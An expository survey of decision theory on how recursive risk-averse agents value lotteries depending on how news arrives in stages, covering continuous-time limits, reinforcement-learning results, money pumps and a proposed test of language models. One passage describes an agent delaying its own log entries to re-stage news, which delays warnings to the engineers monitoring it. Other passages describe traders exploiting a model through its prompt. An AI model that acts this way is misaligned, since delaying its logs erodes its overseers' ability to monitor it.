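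*On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation* (Madan, Pistorius and Stadje, 2013) shows that an agent using nested risk measures can stay cautious about jumps. For processes driven by sudden jumps, it proves that nested spectral measures, which include CVaR, can approach a continuous-time limit that no longer depends on the time steps. This requires a "non-standard scaling" of the parameters. In the limit, the agent plans as if an adversary could change how often jumps of each size occur, within fixed bounds. Gul's agent behaved in much the same way when it faced many small hurdles with a fixed β.

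Economists found the same division between smooth and sudden risks in continuous-time *recursive utility*, which combines an agent's current consumption with the certainty equivalent of its future utility. *Stochastic Differential Utility* (Duffie and Epstein, 1992) shows that if news arrives smoothly and the certainty equivalent has no kinks, risk enters only through the variance of utility, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule for computing the certainty equivalent. Over a very short interval, the agent faces only a small gamble around a value it already knows. Rules that disagree sharply about the Allais paradox can therefore lead to the same choices as expected utility.

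For jumps, Duffie and Epstein conjecture a separate term that depends on the whole size of the jump. Even the entropic rule requires this term. With θ = 1, an agent using that rule treats a small chance of suddenly losing 1 as a risk-neutral agent would treat the same chance of losing 1.72. A calculation using only the mean and variance would give 1.5.

Gul's rule has a kink at the point where disappointment turns into elation, so the amount it subtracts for the risk in a small gamble is proportional to the gamble's standard deviation rather than its variance. Duffie and Epstein sketch a continuous-time version of a rule that amounts to Gul's with linear utility and a fixed β, but they call the analysis "purely formal". A rigorous version would be difficult because a fixed β drives the ticket's value to zero in the random walk.

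Scaling β removes this difficulty, but it also makes the agent look like an expected-utility agent when news arrives smoothly. With c = 1 and coin-flip moves, the limiting value of the ticket is what an agent with utility log(1 + 1.72x) would give it, whatever the initial chance of winning. The two agents value the ticket differently only when some of the news arrives in large pieces.

*Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility* (Skiadas, 2013) further separates the two kinds of risk. It considers certainty equivalents built from smooth divergences, the measures of distance between probability distributions that Lacker paired with risk measures. These certainty equivalents all behave approximately like expected utility when news arrives smoothly, but only the entropic type does when news arrives in jumps. The others give a new class of recursive utilities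 that treat smooth and sudden risks differently, which a designer would want for a helicopter that faces both gusts of wind and engine failure.

Some rules need more caution at each stage as the stages shrink. According to *Continuous-time smooth ambiguity preferences* (Suzuki, 2018), a popular model of caution about unknown probabilities turns into ordinary expected utility as the time interval shortens, so the agent stops reacting to ambiguity. Suzuki changes the model to prevent this. Square-root scaling would make the original problem worse, so a designer can't apply it to every rule.

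### What happens when a learning agent acts more often

A related square root appears in reinforcement learning. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to a learner's estimates when it holds each action for only a short time h. The action's effect on the average return shrinks in proportion to h, but its effect on the rest of the return distribution can shrink more slowly, in proportion to √h.

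In one of their examples, an action moves the agent forward at a speed of 10 and adds random motion, and the agent earns reward at a rate equal to its position for 10 units of time. Without discounting, choosing this action once at h = 0.01 raises the return by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. At h = 0.0001, the average gain is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the learner has to detect an effect about a tenth the size of the noise.

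Wiltzer and colleagues had the learner estimate the difference between an action's return distribution and its current policy's, with that difference divided by √h. They tested this on simulated option trading, averaging results over ten random seeds and models of ten stocks. When the goal was the highest average return, their method beat every competitor except at the two lowest decision frequencies, where it came close to the best. When the learner chose actions by CVaR at 35 decisions a second, it clearly beat a standard distributional method. But the learner applied CVaR to the whole distribution of future returns, not to each step's risk values. Dividing by √h makes the estimates easier to learn but doesn't change how CVaR ranks actions, so these experiments don't test the effect of scaling risk aversion at each stage.

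*Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (Xie, December 2025) avoids stages altogether by applying a risk measure once, to the total reward. The method covers CVaR, the entropic rule and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The agent's state includes its reward so far and the current discount, so ordinary continuous-time learning can solve the problem. The program's time steps then only approximate a continuous process, and a finer grid doesn't make the agent more cautious.

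Xie tested the method on dividing one dollar between two risky assets. The objective was the average return minus a multiple of the variance. The learned policy scored 1.437, against 1.453 for the best possible policy and 1.217 for an even split. The standard deviation of its return was 0.87, about nine times the even split's 0.096, although Xie describes its volatility as slightly larger. The experiment compared policies but did not compare decision frequencies.

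*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, October 2026) proves a bound on *regret*, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes and doesn't get worse as the time step δ between decisions shrinks. A leading earlier guarantee contains the fourth power of the number of steps, so halving the time step multiplies that term by 16 even though the task lasts just as long.

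The proof tracks how much each step can matter. After k episodes, the error in the learner's estimate of how its action affects value is proportional to δ/√k. The loss at one step is proportional to the square of that error, divided by δ, which gives δ/k. An episode of length T has T/δ steps, so its total loss is proportional to T/k, which doesn't depend on δ. The bound can still grow exponentially with T, and Blanchet and colleagues show that this is unavoidable under their general assumptions. The computation required can also grow as the steps get shorter.

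This result is encouraging because it separates how long an agent operates from how often it acts. But it concerns average reward and assumes the environment changes smoothly, so it gives no guarantee for an agent with nested caution or one that faces sudden failures.

### What to use as the size of a stage

In all this work, a stage's size is its duration or follows from it. An agent that also learns by computing might need another unit. None of these studies covers such an agent, so the assessments below of seconds, operations, bits and variance as units are inferences.

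Seconds are a natural unit for rewards and discounting. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learning programs usually count a reward at the end of an interval but discount it as if it came at the start. They tested a correction on a simulated robot arm with target intervals of 40, 80 and 120 milliseconds, adding random variation and a 1 per cent chance of a delay of about a second. Over 100 runs, the corrected version never did worse than the usual one when both were well tuned, and its advantage grew with the interval. A designer can therefore adjust rewards and discounting to elapsed time even when the intervals are irregular.

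Seconds are much less suitable for measuring what an agent learns by thinking. Suppose checking each lemma of the two-lemma ticket takes one second, and β = 1 for a one-second stage. On a chip four times as fast, each check takes a quarter of a second, so square-root scaling halves β and the ticket's value rises from 1/9 to 0.16. The agent would now refuse the sure 1/8 that it used to accept, although it learns the same things in the same order.

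The number of operations needed to reach a result is a poor guide to how much the result matters. Counting operations removes the effect of a faster clock, but an algorithm that needs a quarter as many operations would change the value in the same way. An engineer could also make the agent more cautious by adding operations that do nothing.

Bits measure the information itself. At the start, the agent's uncertainty about whether the two-coin ticket will win is about 0.81 bits. The first coin removes 0.31 bits on average. The second removes 1 bit if the first landed heads and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. The total is 0.81 bits however finely someone divides the news, and pictures of wallpaper contribute nothing because they aren't about the prize. But in ordinary information theory, a completed calculation provides no bits, since its result already followed from what the agent knew.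 To count such calculations, the designer would have to measure bits using the agent's own credences.

The variance of the agent's next change in credence also depends on those credences, and using it to scale risk aversion keeps the speed of the news from affecting the ticket's value. If β is proportional to the standard deviation of each change, the ticket's value under the smooth coin-flip walk with c = 1 approaches 0.165 whether the news takes an hour or a year, even if it speeds up halfway through. If β is scaled by seconds instead, speed matters, because the same change in credence lowers the ticket's value more when it takes longer.

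But smooth news and sudden news can have the same variance. Suppose the agent's credence is 1/2. A stage that moves it up or down by 0.01 with equal probability has a variance of 0.0001. So does a stage in which the credence falls to zero with probability 1/2501 and otherwise rises very slightly. Scaling by standard deviation therefore gives both stages the same β. If β is 0.01 and the payoff equals the agent's credence after the stage, Gul's rule deducts about 25 times as much for the small move as for the chance of total loss. Measuring the stages in bits doesn't separate them well either, since the first provides about 0.0003 bits and the second about 0.0004.

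A better formula for size wouldn't suit every risk-averse agent. *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk* (2020) shows that once jumps are possible, risk-averse agents can disagree about which of two investments is riskier, however short the period, so no single index of risk can match all their rankings. Over a short enough period, a second jump is very unlikely, so the comparison depends on the possible outcomes of a single jump, and agents with different attitudes to risk can rank the same two jumps differently.

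A designer could keep β fixed for jumps and scale it for smooth news, but would then have to decide which changes count as jumps, and that can depend on how often the agent checks its credence. Suppose the credence in the ticket follows a very fine random walk and settles within a second. An agent that checks only at the end of the second sees one jump, and with β = 1 for jumps it values the ticket at 1/7, or about 0.143. An agent that follows every move sees smooth news, and with c = 1 it values the same ticket at about 0.165.

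## Whether an agent can be exploited by re-staging

Whoever controls how the news about the two-coin ticket arrives can move the price Gul's agent puts on it between 1/9 and 1/7, a difference of 2/63, without changing the odds. The ways of collecting that difference vary too much for all of them to be called exploitation. An organiser may actually announce both results at once and charge for doing so. A trader may leave the news unchanged and only describe it differently. An agent with no opponent may spend money, or give up useful information, to rearrange its own news.

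### Paying to hear everything at once

For the two-coin ticket, the gradual resolution premium of 2/63 is small compared with the prize, but it is more than a fifth of the ticket's one-stage value to the agent. *Dynamic Disappointment Aversion* (Artstein-Avidan and Dillenberger, 2010) suggests that the same dislike of gradual news helps explain why people often insure phones and electrical appliances period by period at far more than the fair price.

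Dillenberger takes an example from a newspaper column by Tim Harford. A retailer insured a $90 phone for $1.70 a week, or nearly $90 a year, when the fair price was probably closer to $9 a year.

Gul's rule with β = 1 accounts for very little of that gap. A fair price of $9 implies a 10 per cent chance of losing the phone in a year. The agent would pay up to $16.36 for a year's insurance if the whole year is one stage, and up to $17.08 if every week is a stage. Dividing the year into weeks adds only 72 cents because a rare and sudden loss leaves little uncertainty to divide among the stages, as with the helicopter's crash. For the agent to pay $1.70 a week, β would have to be about 8.5.

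The explanation works much better when there are many separate risks. Suppose a purchasing program manages 100 such phones, whose losses are independent. The fair price for insuring them all is $900 a year. If the program will receive only the year's total, it would pay about $975, since good and bad luck mostly cancel before it applies its rule. If it will receive a separate report on each phone, it would pay $16.36 per phone, or $1,636 in all. An insurer that can arrange separate reports therefore gains about $660 without changing any of the risks.

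### A fair price or extortion

Suppose the organiser of the two-coin ticket normally announces each coin as it lands, and keeping the first result secret until the second coin lands would cost the organiser 0.01. If the holder pays 0.02 for this, the organiser gains 0.01 and the holder gains about 0.012 on its own valuation, so the deal is an ordinary purchase. Now suppose the organiser has always tossed both coins together but, after selling the ticket, threatens to toss them a minute apart unless the holder pays 0.02. The holder again pays 0.02 to hear both results together, but this time that was already the organiser's usual practice.

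One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the organiser would still reveal the coins one at a time if the holder maximized expected utility and so would never pay. If the organiser would, because that is how the game runs, the fee buys a service. The fee is extortion if the only reason to toss the coins separately is to get paid.

If an organiser could release the news over more than two stages, as a random walk in which the chance of winning moves up or down by 1/8 at a time, the ticket would be worth only 1/85. The holder would pay up to 0.131 to prevent this, which is 92 per cent of the ticket's one-stage value.

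The organiser has to know the agent's rule to make such threats. Duraj and He (2024), in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, study an agent that reacts to changes in its beliefs and gives a large piece of news less weight than the same news in instalments. This agent likes to get good news gradually and bad news all at once, so it would prefer a row of hurdles to one-shot resolution. Threatening it with hurdles would therefore fail, but Gul's agent dislikes hurdles even more than repeated tries.

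An agent that can leave its messages unopened doesn't need to pay. If the first coin's result comes in an envelope and the agent waits for the second before opening either, the coins form a single stage again. A language model usually can't do this, because it processes whatever appears in its prompt. But its designer can add a mailbox that holds reports until all of them have arrived. The delay doesn't harm the agent as long as it has no use for the early report.

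### Buying and reselling the same ticket

A trader who changes only the description of a ticket gives the agent nothing for its money. Suppose the organiser will write both coin results to a file, and the agent hasn't decided how to read them. The trader can truthfully describe the ticket as two coins that must both land heads, or as one draw with four equally likely results, one of which wins.

1. The trader describes the ticket as two coins. The agent values it at 1/9, or about 0.111, and sells it for 0.112.
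2. The trader describes the same ticket as one draw. The agent values it at 1/7, or about 0.143, and buys it back for 0.142.
3. The agent holds the ticket it started with and is 0.030 poorer.

With finer prices, the loss approaches 2/63 a round. Even at 0.030 a round, the agent loses more than the whole prize after 34 rounds, before the organiser has tossed a coin.

The trader needs several things for this to work:

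- The agent must take its stages from the wording of the offer.
- The agent must price each offer on its own, ignoring the fact that it has just sold the same ticket for less.
- Both trades must happen before any result comes in.
- The trader must know roughly where the agent's two prices lie, which a few trial offers would reveal.

An agent that remembers its last sale could refuse to buy the ticket back, and one that foresees the whole cycle wouldn't sell in the first place. The trade needs a small change to meet Gustafsson's standard for a money pump. As it stands, the agent doesn't know in advance what it will face, and an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational.

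Suppose the agent currently sees the ticket as one draw, worth 1/7. The trader announces that in a minute he will describe it as two coins and offer 1/8. The agent can predict that it will then value the ticket at 1/9 and sell, which by its present valuation would lose it 1/7 − 1/8, or 1/56. It will therefore pay the trader up to 1/56 to keep quiet. It ends up with the ticket and less money, although it knew everything beforehand and could have kept the ticket for free by turning down the offer. The threat is believable because a trader who cares only about average winnings would gladly pay 1/8 for a one-in-four chance of winning 1.

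A fixed rule for drawing stages blocks both versions. The ticket is worth 1/7 if the specification requires the agent to read the whole file in one operation, and 1/9 if it requires two, however the trader describes the reading. Either way, the agent's buying and selling prices are the same, so the trader cannot profit. A stage-invariant rule, such as the entropic one, gives the same protection without a list of stages.

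The protection comes from applying one rule consistently, so it doesn't help a designer choose the rule. Counting a stage at every tick of the processor's clock would stop this trader just as well, provided the ticks didn't depend on anything he said. The agent must also recognise that the two descriptions concern the same ticket, which is easy with coins but not with mathematics. If a trader offers one ticket on a claim and another on two lemmas that are jointly equivalent to it, an agent that hasn't noticed the equivalence can't match the two tickets' stages.

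Hill (2013) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that when we check whether someone's plans agree with their later preferences, we should use the contingencies the person envisages and plans for, instead of ones a theorist selects. By the same principle, a trader could not impose stages on an agent that doesn't envisage them. This gives a language model less protection, because a trader who writes part of the prompt can influence what the model envisages.

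### An agent that rearranges its own news

An agent can also do the re-staging itself, by batching its sensor readings, delaying its logs or declining free information. Two earlier examples are the robot that would accept a loss to have two readings switched off and the Gul agent that would accept a loss to get the results of its own computations together. Nobody profits from these choices, but they can deprive the agent and the people who rely on it of useful information.

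As we saw, if the price offered for the two-coin ticket is below 1/21, Gul's agent turns down the chance to see the first coin and then sell. Looking would raise its average payoff by half the price, so refusing can cost it almost 1/42, nearly a tenth of the ticket's average payout.

This agent isn't averse to information in general. Dillenberger proves that an agent always prefers one-shot resolution if and only if it always ranks perfect information above any partial report. Complete information settles everything in one stage and lets the agent take the best action in every case. Gul's agent would choose to look at both coins early. A designer who wants such an agent to keep its sensors on should therefore give it complete results when they are available. In a long task they often aren't, because part of the outcome hasn't happened yet.

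Hill defends the more general claim that, outside expected utility, information has negative value only if it compromises other information the agent had expected to receive. Whether this covers Gul's agent depends on what counts as compromising. An agent that looks at the first coin early still learns every fact it would have learned, but it can no longer learn both facts together, which is a recursive agent's only objection to looking early.

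How an agent can re-stage itself depends on how the designer defines a stage. If a stage is a new reading, the robot must switch off a sensor or batch its readings. If a stage is a new line in the log, the robot need only delay writing the first result so that both results fit on one line. It still learns the same facts in the same order, but its valuation of the ticket rises from 1/9 to 1/7, so it would spend up to 2/63 of real resources on the edit. If engineers use the log to monitor the robot, they get their warning later.

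Not letting the agent change the schedule would prevent this, but it would also keep the agent from making sensible choices about its sensors, such as waiting for a clearer picture or saving power when nothing is moving.

### The money pump against violations of independence

According to an older argument, anyone who violates the independence axiom can end up "making book against himself", which means accepting a series of trades that leaves him worse off. In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) remarks that people widely quoted this argument although apparently nobody had written it out, and he works out when it holds.

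Green imagines an outsider who knows the agent's preferences and can do two things. The outsider can present a risk as a compound lottery that resolves in stages the agent can see. At an intermediate stage, the outsider can also offer to swap whatever risk remains for something the agent prefers. The Allais choices show how this works on a Gul agent that reduces compound lotteries:

1. The agent starts with a 25 per cent chance of 3000, which it values at 429.
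2. The outsider offers to replace the 3000, if it comes up, with an 80 per cent chance of 4000. The agent would then have a 20 per cent chance of 4000 overall, which it values at 444, so it pays 15 for the swap.
3. If the 25 per cent chance comes up, the agent holds a gamble that it now values at 2667. The outsider offers the original 3000 back for 300, and the agent accepts.

The agent has its original prospects again, but it has paid 15 in every case and another 300 whenever it wins. Green proves that if an agent judges lotteries only by their final probabilities and violates independence, there is some starting gamble from which an outsider can do this to it. He notes that Menahem Yaari had stated a very similar theorem in 1985.

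To avoid any risk of loss, the outsider must tie the new lottery to the event that decides the old one. Without that link, the agent still ends up with a worse distribution of payoffs, but the outsider can lose on a single deal and has to rely on making many. Making many deals could be easier with artificial agents, because an outsider who finds the right offers for one copy of an agent can repeat them with every other copy that runs the same rule.

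Green shows that the outsider can't lead an agent that starts with only cash to a dominated result if the agent's preferences are *quasi-convex*, meaning that a random mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. For each swap such an agent accepts, at least one branch of the new lottery is at least as good as what it gave up. Following those branches to the end leads to a payoff at least as high as the original cash, so the agent can't be certain to lose. Gul's rule is quasi-convex because it satisfies *betweenness*, meaning that an agent that likes two lotteries equally likes any mixture of them just as much. Even a Gul agent that reduces is therefore safe when it starts with only cash, though not when it holds a ticket.

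A recursive agent avoids the pump by refusing the swap at the second step because, as in the original Allais example, it values a 25 per cent chance of the gamble at only 381. More generally, no series of swaps that it accepts in a fixed tree can leave it with its original ticket and less money. It accepts a swap at some point in the tree only if the swap doesn't lower the value there, and such a swap can't lower the value at the start either. Getting the original ticket back with less money would lower the value at the start. Green's theorem doesn't contradict this, because his agents reduce compound lotteries. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* observes that a group of earlier papers on dynamic consistency also assumes reduction.

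Mark Machina's reply to the argument keeps reduction. As Gul and Lantto (1990) explain in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, he instead rejects the argument's unstated assumption that an agent ignores past risks. An agent that has come through a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing has borne that risk, and may treat it as consumed instead of irrelevant. Machina's agent would pay 15 for the swap and, if the remaining 25 per cent chance came up, would keep the 80 per cent gamble as planned. It would get the prospects it preferred at the start, so the outsider would gain nothing from a second offer. This reply is close to resolute choice and shares the difficulties that Gustafsson raised about it.

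Gul and Lantto find the reply compelling but doubt that past risks should always matter. Suppose every option the agent has now was also available at the start, and one it considered best then is still available. The agent has neither lost nor gained anything that would give it reason for disappointment or elation, so choosing that option should still be right. They show that, for a consistent agent, this modest requirement is equivalent to betweenness. It is also equivalent to a weak form of working backwards, in which the agent can settle its choice on one branch without knowing what it will do on the others.

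Gul's rule meets this requirement. A designer who prefers Machina's approach over full recursion can therefore keep some of the convenience of dynamic programming, although the right choice at a given point may depend on the larger tree around it.

### When the trees themselves are for sale

Recursion protects the agent within a single tree, but the organiser of the two-coin ticket is selling a different tree. Whether the agent is still protected depends on who can change a tree after the sale.

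A recursive agent assigns a single number to every combination of gamble and tree. If all the descriptions are accurate, each trade it accepts leaves it with at least as high a number as before, so no series of trades can return it to where it started with less money. Suppose it sells a trader a ticket that will really resolve in two stages for 0.112, then buys one that will really resolve at once for 0.142. It has lost 0.030 but gained a quicker resolution, which it values at about 0.032. To profit again, the trader would have to turn the new ticket back into a two-stage one while the agent held it, and the agent wouldn't agree to that without compensation.

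This reasoning also extends Green's result about cash. A recursive agent that starts with cash and always prefers more to less can't trade its way to a sure loss, whether or not its rule is quasi-convex.

The protection fails if someone can change the tree without the agent's consent. An organiser who still controls the announcements after selling the ticket can do this, and so can a bystander if only decision points count as stages. Suppose the trader promises to make no offers before the payout and sells the agent the ticket for 0.142. An accomplice then announces that he will offer an early look at the second coin for a fee. As before, this lowers the ticket's value to the agent to 1/9. The trader buys the ticket back for 0.112, the accomplice withdraws the offer, and they repeat the cycle, all without tossing a coin or lying about the ticket.

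An agent that foresaw the accomplice would value the ticket at 1/9 from the start, so it wouldn't pay 0.142 and the pump would fail. But it would then put the lower value on every ticket whose holder might receive an offer, which in an open market is nearly every ticket. The alternative is to define a stage so that outsiders can't trigger one.

By Green's standard, an agent that pays 2/63 once for a real change in how the news arrives has lost something. Green looks only at the distribution of final payoffs, and the agent now has the same chance of winning and less money. For Gustafsson, a final outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent that cares about hearing both results together has got something for its money.

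Gustafsson's definition is more generous to recursive agents, but a defender could stretch it to excuse the victim of the buy-and-resell trade by claiming that the agent cares about the words "one draw". This excuse is weak because the agent gains nothing lasting from a change of wording. The trader can reverse the change for free and then charge the agent for it again. When the resolution really changes, the agent at least experiences the sequence of news it paid for.

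Not caring how news arrives also has a drawback. Kubler and colleagues point out that standard models of saving can't combine indifference to when risk resolves with two other properties that economists often want, time consistency and separate attitudes to time and to risk. An agent that is indifferent to the timing of news must then do without one of those two.

### What people choose

People don't behave consistently enough for a designer to infer from them which of these agents is the natural one. *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity* (Zarate-Pina, 2021) compared lotteries resolved in one draw with lotteries resolved in two, in an online experiment with students. When the probabilities were known, a majority strictly disliked gradual resolution, whether the chance of winning was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. When the probabilities were unknown, most preferred gradual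 resolution if winning was unlikely and disliked it otherwise.

*The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern among 125 students, even with known probabilities. Each student picked one of three closed boxes and won $10 if it contained a prize. They could have their own box opened first, which immediately showed whether they had won, or last, after the other two had been opened a minute apart.

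With one prize among the three boxes, opening another box first either shows that the student has lost or raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2. Most students chose to have another box opened first. With two prizes, opening another box first either shows that the student has won or lowers the chance from 2/3 to 1/2, and students were more inclined to have their own box opened immediately.

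Gul's disappointment rule can't produce this reversal. With β = 1, an agent would pay about 33 cents to avoid the gradual version in either problem. When there is one prize, it values the chance at 1/5 of the prize in one stage and 1/6 in two. When there are two prizes, the values are 1/2 and 7/15. The experimenters, who include Faruk Gul himself, suggest that people put special weight on the best and worst moments along the way. Someone with these tastes would pay for gradual news in one problem and for immediate news in the other, so a seller could charge the same person for both.

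Other experiments they review found different preferences. When three dice decided a prize, 45 per cent of subjects wanted all three rolled on the first day, 31 per cent wanted one rolled each day for three days, and 24 per cent wanted all three rolled on the third day. In another study, subjects overall preferred reports that are more decisive about good outcomes than about bad ones, the opposite of what most of the 125 students chose with one prize.

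### How to test a language model

A test for language models should separate the effect of wording from the effect of how the results arrive. An experimenter could offer a model four versions of the two-coin ticket, describing it as either two coins or one draw and delivering the results in either one message or two. Every version would state that the overall chance of winning is 1/4, so a difference in price couldn't come from a failure to multiply. The model would have nothing to do between messages, and splitting the results wouldn't affect its chance of winning.

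The experimenter would find the model's price for each version by repeatedly offering a range of sure amounts in random order. Prices are better evidence than explanations because a model trained on textbooks may well state that all four tickets are equivalent and then price them differently. The payoff should affect the rest of the task, such as extra attempts or a larger budget for tool calls.

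Under Gul's rule with linear utility, the ticket is worth 1/(4 + 3β) in one stage and 1/(2 + β)² in two, so the one-stage price determines β and therefore the two-stage price. A model that pays 0.182 for the ticket in one stage has a β of about 0.5 and should pay 0.16 for it in two. A model that follows expected utility or the entropic rule should pay the same for all four versions, however cautious it is.

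If the price changes with how the results are delivered but not with the wording, the model may have a preference about how news arrives, and someone could charge it for the kind of delivery it prefers. If the wording alone changes the price, the model is open to the buy-and-resell trade. The experimenter could then attempt that trade, once within a single conversation and once with each offer in a fresh one. A model that loses money only in the fresh conversations is protected only by its memory, so a trader could exploit it by opening a new conversation for each offer.
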